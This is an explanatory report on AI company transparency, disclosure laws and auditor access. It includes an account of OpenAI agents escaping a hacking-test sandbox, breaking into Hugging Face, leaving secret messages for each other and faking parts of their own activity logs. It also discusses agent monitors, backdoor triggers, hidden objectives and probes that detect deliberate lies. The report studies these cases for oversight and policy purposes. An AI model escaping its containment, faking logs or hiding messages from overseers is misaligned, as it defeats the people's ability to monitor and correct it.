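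Publishing the results of risk tests can hurt a company's sales or help someone sue it. Only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) earned the point for testing a model's risks before release and publishing the results when they released it. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, but no outsider could repeat those tests.

Releasing a model's weights lets outsiders run the model and study its behaviour, but doesn't reveal what went into it. Companies with open-weight models scored higher on average, though Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all finished in the bottom half. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires.

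Companies in broadly similar positions make very different choices about what to publish, so incentives don't fully explain disclosure. On almost every major subject outside acceptable use policies, some companies scored close to zero and others close to full marks. Asking companies for information also has some effect. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft, some for the first time in response to questions from the Index.

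### What the score misses

A company earns a point for making a clear enough statement, but the statement could still be false. OpenAI had to explain how website owners could opt out of its crawler, GPTBot, to earn the point for it, but did not have to prove that GPTBot obeys them. Another indicator covers how the people who produce training data are paid and protected, and a company can earn that point by saying it doesn't know. That admission is useful, but it doesn't tell people campaigning for those workers what they are paid.

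The total also gives every point equal weight. A company earns one point for publishing its terms of use and one for publishing the results of risk tests at release. Disclosing energy, carbon and water use earns three points altogether. Someone choosing a supplier on environmental grounds would look at different indicators from someone worried about biological weapons, and neither would learn much from the total.

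A high score on the Index also doesn't mean that a company is safe. For instance, a company earns a point for disclosing the level of risk it would consider unacceptable, even if that level is recklessly high. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades companies on safety itself. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (WBUR, 2026) reports that no company got better than a C+ in the institute's July 2026 edition. The evaluators accused Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI of weakening earlier commitments. A company can do this and still be transparent if it announces the change clearly.

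The Index also scores only one flagship product per company, so it would not have covered a model like Claude Mythos Preview during the six weeks when only Anthropic's staff were using it. This limitation matters more for frontier developers than for most of the other companies in the Index.

### System cards and risk reports

A system card, like the one for Mythos Preview, covers a particular model. Some companies publish similar documents called "model cards" or technical reports. Wan and colleagues found that these documents often leave out basic facts, such as the model's size and architecture. OpenAI, for example, scored zero for basic information about o3, although its detailed system card helped it earn 60% of the points on risks.

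Cards are most useful if they appear before people start relying on the model. Google (Gemini 2.5), Meta (Llama 4) and xAI (Grok 3) all failed to earn the point for publishing risk test results on time. A company can score zero because its results came late, were too thin or never appeared. The deadline can also be vague. Google told the Index that it may test a model internally, then give it to trusted testers, then to a small group of users before a wider release. A company that works this way could publish its card on "release day" after many people had already used the model.

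A risk report covers the company as a whole. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that these reports should be the main way companies tell the public about catastrophic risks. Each report would contain all the significant evidence that would help a reader estimate the risk now and in the near future. It would say whether the company had kept its safety commitments and describe security breaches, misbehaviour by models, and mistakes that could become more dangerous later. It would also include interviews with employees and list the risks the company could not rule out, but it would not have to estimate the overall risk. The company would redact the report under a published policy, and independent experts would comment on whether the redactions had removed anything important.

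The main alternative is the safety case, which Ball and Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish. Greenblatt objects partly because researchers whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons to believe it, and their employer will want the argument to make the company look good. He also thinks a company would very likely carry on even if its staff could not write a convincing safety case, so asking for one would mostly produce bad safety cases. A risk report has to include the strongest evidence on both sides, so at least it is somebody's job to look for problems. Greenblatt accepts that managers could also pressure the people who write it.

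The best objection, which Greenblatt raises himself, is that his approach takes the burden of proof off the company. There will probably be little evidence about a new model, and the company can keep it that way by not looking for more. If the company has to make a safety case and can't, critics can say that it has failed to show that the model is safe and should pause. If it only has to publish a risk report, the same lack of evidence can look like a lack of danger. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on the developer. But he doubts that a poor safety case would alarm people enough to act, and suggests that companies could include a safety case in the risk report for outsiders to criticise.

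Whether a safety case or Greenblatt's report is better depends largely on whether anyone can stop the company. If nobody can, as under Ball and Kokotajlo's plan, a bad safety case would bring the company little more than criticism, and Greenblatt's report would probably be more useful to outsiders. If a regulator could block a model until the company presented a convincing safety case, thin evidence would count against the company, and the burden-of-proof argument would be much stronger.

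Greenblatt does not insist on the full version immediately, but he is sympathetic to requiring it once AI can substantially speed up AI research, for example by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. Outsiders could not tell when that had happened without information that only the companies have.

### How much of its own research does AI do?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests can show that a model is good at programming, but not how much it speeds up the work of the company that built it. That evidence has to come from inside the company. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that such evidence consists almost entirely of "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

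In September 2026, Anthropic published an unusually detailed release of this kind, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. To measure the first, Anthropic created an R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

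According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and none was at AL5. If AI is starting to build its successors, new capabilities may arrive sooner than schools, unions or government departments had planned for. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the share led by Claude the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index behind these figures measures who does the work, and a company could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI without finishing its next model proportionally faster.

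IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic produced the 26% figure. The company sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude evaluator then assigned automation levels.

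Outsiders can follow this method, but they can't repeat it or easily check the judgements, because the tasks and records are private. Nearly two-thirds of the work was at AL3, one level below "leads", so a judge slightly more generous about what counts as supervision could have produced a much higher figure, and a stricter one a lower figure. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Anthropic wants other companies to publish similar numbers, but there is no standard method, so a reader who saw 26% from Anthropic and 40% from a competitor would not know which company had automated more.

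The figures on oversight are also hard for outsiders to interpret. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A monitor checked each action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. That may mean the agents rarely tried anything dangerous, or that the monitor missed many dangerous actions. To find out, someone would have to examine decisions the monitor allowed. Anthropic also reported that about 6% of its AI research computation went to safety work during one week in July. It called the estimate conservative, but the public can't see what it counted as safety.

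Anthropic says it will let independent evaluators verify such figures from inside the company. METR has already examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, with far more access than the public has. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

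## What must companies disclose by law, and to whom?

Companies wrote most of the documents described so far voluntarily, but a few laws now make some disclosure mandatory. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and California's law since 1 January 2026, while New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Each requires companies to publish some information and send other information to officials, mostly in confidence.

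### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers "frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. If a frontier developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties.

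A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company protects unreleased model weights, when it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The company decides what to promise, but must then keep its promises. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the change and the reason for it within 30 days. Companies can still weaken their commitments, as the Future of Life Institute accused four of them of doing, but they must disclose the change. The law may also encourage vague frameworks, because a company can be fined for breaking a promise but is much less likely to be fined for making a modest one.

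A frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new model. A smaller developer only has to give its web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. A system card containing the required information counts as a report. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with the risks.

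SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. A union would not learn from SB 53 disclosures which jobs a model could automate. A school would learn the model's languages and intended uses, but not how well it writes essays. SB 53 doesn't cover training data either, though an earlier California law requires companies to post documentation about the data used to train generative AI systems.

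Some information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Californians can't obtain these reports under the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must produce an annual report that combines details of the incidents it has reviewed and leaves out names. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office doesn't have to review their reports as it does the developers'.

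Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They don't need outside approval for the redactions, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. But it is difficult for outsiders to discover that a statement is false. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to it. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The penalty applies only to large developers, so smaller ones must report incidents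 but face no fine under SB 53 if they don't.

In August 2026, seven months after the law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same thresholds and much of the same wording. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A company needs that office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on its own timetable.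 A second violation can cost $3 million.

New York also requires large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The Act requires the statement to include only the company's identity, addresses, main owners and contact people, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. A more important difference is that the new office can write rules, including extra reporting or publication requirements, so New York could require companies to tell the public more without passing another law.

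Illinois also requires an audit. The governor signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check that the developer has complied with the publication rules and its own framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes.

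Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state gets the redacted copy too. Even if officials ask to see the report itself, the company can make the permitted redactions. A private auditor, paid by the company, may therefore see more than the officials who enforce the law. The auditor checks whether the company did what it promised, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

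SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would also have required annual audits, but SB 53 left them out. Auditing a company's compliance is different from testing its models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in autumn 2026 that no law required outside testing of models. Illinois's audit won't necessarily include such tests.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches this threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

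Providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can request, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. The public therefore gets more information about training data in Europe than under SB 53. Companies scored worst on this subject in the Transparency Index.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet their duties under the Act. Meta declined to sign it, but the duties apply whether or not a company signs. Companies that sign give the AI Office their risk framework and a detailed report on each model with systemic risk. They publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. NPR notes that the Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them.

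The Commission can request information, examine a model itself, and, as a last resort, order a company to withdraw it from the market. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

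| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Full duties apply to | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | The same | The same | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Public sees | Risk framework and release report | The same, plus a list of registered developers | The same as New York, plus redacted audit | Training data summary; sometimes summaries of risk documents |
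| Officials receive in confidence | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | The same | The same | Technical documents on request, incident reports; full risk documents under the code |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Company may withhold from the public | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details | The same | The same | Commercially sensitive and security-sensitive details |
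| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Following one model through the rules

Suppose a large American company starts training a model called Heron in March 2027. The company has registered in New York and Illinois, so officials there have its ownership and contact details, but it doesn't have to tell them about Heron. If it intends to sell the model in Europe and expects it to pass the EU threshold, it has to notify the European Commission. The Commission could hear about Heron months before California officials do. It must publish a list of such models, but may protect confidential business information.

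In April, the company's engineers begin using Heron to write code. The three state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report yet. If it assesses whether this internal use could be catastrophic, it must include a summary of the assessment in its next submission to the states, probably by July. In California, only officials with a specific need to know may read it. The public can read the general rules for internal models in the company's framework. If the company relaxes those rules in June, the public will find out within 30 days but won't learn that Heron was the reason.

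An outside evaluator tests Heron in July. Lending a model to someone mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment either, so the public still doesn't know about Heron. Giving the model to fifty other companies to use would count, even if ordinary customers couldn't get it. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 worked this way. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report even when it releases a frontier model only to selected partners.

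The company releases Heron in September and publishes its transparency report the same day, five months after its staff started using the model. Until then, the American laws don't require the company to tell the public anything about Heron itself. A cautious customer could find some answers in the report, but it comes too late for a school that wanted to prepare over the summer. An announcement of the kind Ball and Kokotajlo proposed might have given the school several months' notice.

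In 2028, the first Illinois auditor could look at how the company handled Heron. The company may have replaced Heron by then, so the public would be reading about a model few people still used. The audit would still be useful evidence about whether the company keeps its promises.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

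SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

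The attack doesn't seem to fit the first three. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but neither Mission Local nor KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports any injuries, or damage anywhere near $1 billion.

The fourth kind doesn't require an injury, but it has an exception for tests that published accounts describe too simply. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite Mission Local for their conclusion that the attack did not trigger mandatory reporting. They describe the law as covering death, bodily injury, and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

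The statute's exception is narrower, covering only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" means deceiving the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. If OpenAI had been testing whether a model would trick its monitors, and the model had done so, OpenAI would not have had to report it. But OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking. According to KQED, it had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment. OpenAI could reply that it had switched off the models' safety filters and asked them to defeat security systems, so it was bound to see some of this behaviour. That is a reasonable argument, but the statute's wording doesn't settle whether the exception applies.

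There is also some evidence of deception. According to Mission Local's account of METR's report, the agents also left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring, whereas exploiting a software flaw to reach the internet gets around a control without necessarily deceiving anyone. METR published the report in late August, after the hearing, so the official gave the state's answer before the public saw the most relevant evidence.

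The hardest part to satisfy is "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could point out that the agents were trying to do well on a test and that the known damage was limited. But an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control are two of the three kinds of conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and about 700 agents took part. The law doesn't specify how large an increase counts as "material".

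Goyal and colleagues are therefore right about how California treated the attack, but the statute is more open to interpretation than their summary suggests. An official could have made a respectable case for requiring a report. The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why the fourth category didn't cover this incident. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation of the attack.

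The wider problem is that SB 53 mostly requires companies to report incidents only after people have been hurt. According to the Assembly's analysis, late amendments limited some categories to actual harm. The law's whistleblower section still has a wider definition, which covers the theft of a model's weights even if it only damages property. New York and Illinois copied the narrower definition almost word for word. If the same attack happened there in 2027, the company would have less time to report it but could give the same reasons for not doing so. A signatory to the EU code would find it harder to justify not reporting, because the code requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, whether or not it injures anyone.

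A spokesperson for California's governor told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The law requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model and the two kinds of developer, not to the definition of an incident. Officials in New York and Illinois could suggest a better definition of an incident, because the annual reports there must include any recommended changes to those states' laws.

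Writing a better definition won't be easy. If companies had to report every odd thing a model did in testing, officials might miss the serious cases among thousands of trivial ones. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares this with the 2022 federal law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years after Congress passed it.

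The public still found out about the attack because Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI came forward days later. OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. KQED notes that California requires companies to publicly disclose certain data breaches but has no such rule for escaped AI models. Even if OpenAI had filed a report under SB 53, the report would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services and stayed confidential.

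### A federal bill and a voluntary accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which a bipartisan group of representatives introduced in July 2026. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill uses the same threshold as the state laws, 10²⁶ operations. It would create a system of mandatory disclosures, audits and licensed independent verifiers, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. The bill would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

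That power would be a real decision right. The three states can fine a company for hiding a danger, but their laws don't let officials stop it from releasing a dangerous model that it has honestly described. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

California, New York and Illinois can all accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include comparable audits. In New York, companies that follow the federal rule must still send the state a copy of each report. California's SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, so the government could use contracts to limit the law's reach.

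The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump unveiled an accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. According to NPR, the companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions and values, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. NPR did not report any promise to publish the auditor's findings. Illinois's law is more demanding because it requires the company to publish the auditor's report, though the company may redact parts of it.

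### Rules the public can't read

The federal government also reviews models before release, but the public knows very little about how. According to Hatheway, the administration was considering a plan in May 2026 to give officials early access to new models. One option would have put the National Security Agency, the White House cyber director and the director of national intelligence in charge. A review would not necessarily have blocked a release.

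By August officials had a framework for voluntary reviews. Semafor reported that they described it to a handful of technology companies at a private meeting, where they said they would not publish it but would hold a public event later that month to promote it. People in the industry worried that companies that hadn't been invited wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

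The White House did not tell Semafor why it was keeping the framework private. There could be a good reason to withhold parts of it, such as the exact tests reviewers use, which might help a company prepare its model to pass or show an attacker which weaknesses worry the government most. But officials could still publish who conducts the reviews, what companies have to hand over and what happens when a model does badly.

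SB 53 keeps companies' reports confidential too, but anyone can read its rules. When the Office of Emergency Services decided that the Hugging Face attack wasn't reportable, legislators could question its officials in public, and anyone who disagreed could compare the decision with the law. If federal reviewers approve a dangerous model, people outside the meeting won't be able to tell whether the reviewers broke their own rules or the rules were too weak.

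## What access does an auditor need, and what stays hidden even then?

Illinois will entitle auditors to everything reasonably necessary for their work, and the EU's code of practice calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Neither phrase settles whether an auditor may only send the model questions or may also examine its inner workings, read the company's records and interview its staff. The access an auditor needs depends on what they are trying to find out. They can learn a lot about whether a chatbot will explain how to make nerve gas by asking it, but questioning the chatbot reveals little about whether the company ignored a worrying test result.

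### Ways to examine a model and its developer

With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs. The auditor may still be able to test models that ordinary customers can't use, such as an unreleased model or a helpful-only version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

Grey-box access adds some information about what happens inside the model. An auditor may see, for example, the probability a language model gives each possible next word before it picks one. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model. The auditor can read the weights, record the activations (the numbers the model computes while it works on an input) and calculate gradients, which show how a small change would affect the output. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it further).

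*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how the developer built and uses the model, including training data, code, documents and internal test results. Auditors may also want to interview staff, because people don't always follow their employer's written procedures.

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
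|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Does the model help with this request? | Would an input that nobody has tried make it misbehave? |
| Grey-box | How close did the model come to giving a different answer? | Which books did the developer train it on? |
| White-box | Does a little extra training bring out a dangerous ability? | Did managers follow the company's release rules? |
| Training data | Had the model already seen the test questions? | How will the model behave with customers? |
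| Records | What did the company's own tests find before release? | What did people decide without writing it down? |
| Staff | How do people make decisions in practice? | What has everyone at the company missed? |

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, use an example from GPT-4 to show why training data matters. The model impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making pictures with code. But people have posted many TikZ drawings of animals online, and the feat is less impressive if the model was trained on them. An auditor who could search the training data could check whether it was.

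Researchers draw the boundaries between these types differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. If a report specifies only "grey-box access", readers therefore can't tell exactly what the auditor could do.

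### What a thousand clean tests leave open

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and an auditor runs n independent tests under the same conditions. The chance that one test goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 tests, the formula gives these results:

| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 tests reveal a failure | Expected failures in 10 million uses |
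|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.99% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 100 |

An auditor who sees no failures can use the same formula to calculate the highest plausible failure rate. The usual method is to solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, the failure rate at which n tests would have only a 5% chance of all being clean. When n is large, p is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean tests, the 95% upper bound is about 0.3%. A product that failed that often would fail about 30,000 times in 10 million uses. The auditor would need about three million clean tests to lower the bound to one in a million.

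The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but 1,000 tests are too few to distinguish zero from one in 10,000. How much this matters depends on how harmful the failure is. A company could tolerate 30,000 wrong answers about the capital of Australia, but not 30,000 working recipes for a nerve agent.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, which is often untrue. If an auditor writes ten questions and rewords each a hundred times, the 1,000 tests may provide little more evidence than ten would. Someone trying to misuse the model will rephrase a refused request until something works, so the requests that matter most are far from a random sample. The company may also connect the released model to tools that the auditor never saw, or release a different version. And the auditor has to notice a failure, which is hard if the model has written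 plausible code with a subtle flaw.

Some failures occur only with an exact input. Someone could tamper with a model so that it misbehaves only when a message contains a particular eight-letter code. There are about 209 billion such codes, so random testing would almost certainly miss the right one. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding hidden triggers of this kind, known as backdoors.

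Access to a model's word probabilities can make testing much more efficient. If a model gives a forbidden one-word answer a probability of 0.2%, an auditor who only reads its replies would expect to see that answer twice in 1,000 tries, while one who can see the probabilities would find that risk on the first try. This works less well for long answers, because the model could word the same dangerous instructions in many ways.

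### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which lets an auditor only send inputs and see outputs, isn't enough for an audit. Auditors can't try every input, and they can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to discuss explosives, for example, the model itself may have refused, or a filter may have blocked a detailed answer. The difference matters because someone who stole the model could run it without the filter. A developer who knows what the auditor will ask can also change the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying problem.

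With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search automatically for inputs that break the safeguards, instead of relying on people to think of them. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which can bring out dangerous abilities that it has but doesn't normally show. In an auditing game that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

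Sarah Cen, one of Goyal's co-authors, had earlier defended black-box testing with Rohan Alur in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They call black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, but point out that it exposes fewer secrets than deeper access. The same test can also suit very different systems, because the auditor doesn't need to know how a system works. They also claim that the results will match how the system behaves in practice. That is true only if the company releases the system the auditor tested, and if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

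These positions are compatible, because the minimum access an auditor needs may still not be enough. Companies want to know exactly how much more an auditor needs, since anything extra they share could leak. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" for checking an AI system than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but their paper doesn't measure how much each additional level of access helps an auditor.

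### Measuring what access adds

Goyal and colleagues measured this in three simulated audits, each with a small neural network called a probe as the auditor. They trained the probe on examples with known answers and scored it on examples it had not seen. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and its number of parameters (adjustable numbers), which stood for the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

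| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much does the model favour one of two groups over the other? | Has the developer swapped in the model's answer to some other input? | Did the model lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Access, from least to most | Yes-or-no prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | The same | Reply text, word probabilities, six hidden layers |
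| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Between 1 and 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

A hidden layer is a stage of calculation between a model's input and its output. The researchers revealed the layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

In the fairness audit, more access to the model made little difference. The auditor was estimating the gap between two groups, which can run from 0 to 1. More access cut the probe's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A bigger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information the auditor needs. With 100 queries and a large probe, the yes-or-no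 predictions alone gave quite accurate estimates. A company that wanted to keep its model's internals private could offer this auditor more queries instead, and the audit would lose very little accuracy.

The manipulation audit had the opposite result. The simulated developer cheated by reporting the model's response to a similar input on which the model had reached the opposite conclusion with about the same confidence. The researchers scored the probe by how often it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random honest response, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Given only the yes-or-no predictions, the probe scored about 0.5 however many queries and parameters it had. It couldn't detect that the answer was wrong for that input without prior information about how the model worked.

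The raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first layer 0.05. The researchers suggest that the first layer helps because it still carries information about the input that later layers have lost. More queries helped only when the probe had access to more than the prediction, and only up to about 100 per model.

For the audit of lies, the team used transcripts in which a language model had to say whether a simple statement was true. The model was instructed either to be honest or to deceive. For example, when asked whether Bishkek was the name of a city, Llama correctly said in one transcript that it was the capital of Kyrgyzstan, and falsely said in another that it was a traditional Kyrgyz dish. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

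Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 transcripts to 3,000 added about 0.17 without hidden layers and about 0.06 with them. Making the probe 25 times bigger added at most 0.035. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, did about as well as the best probes in almost every case, so computing power did not limit these auditors.

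Whether extra transcripts could replace access depended on the model. With the largest probe, the scores were:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 |

An auditor would do better working from transcripts than from the hidden layer when auditing Mistral, but much better with the hidden layer when auditing Qwen. The auditor could not know this in advance, so a rule based on experience with one model could be badly wrong for another.

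The researchers then tested the trained probes on three new kinds of lie. In one, a model denied knowing the answer when the person asking had announced a harmful purpose. In another, it deliberately chose the wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In the third, it described its character as the opposite of what it normally claimed. With full access and all the transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. On the multiple-choice lies, Llama's probe scored 0.49 and Mistral's 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. More training transcripts made the results worse in seven of the eleven combinations of model and lie. The probes had probably learned to recognise one kind of lie instead of lying in general.

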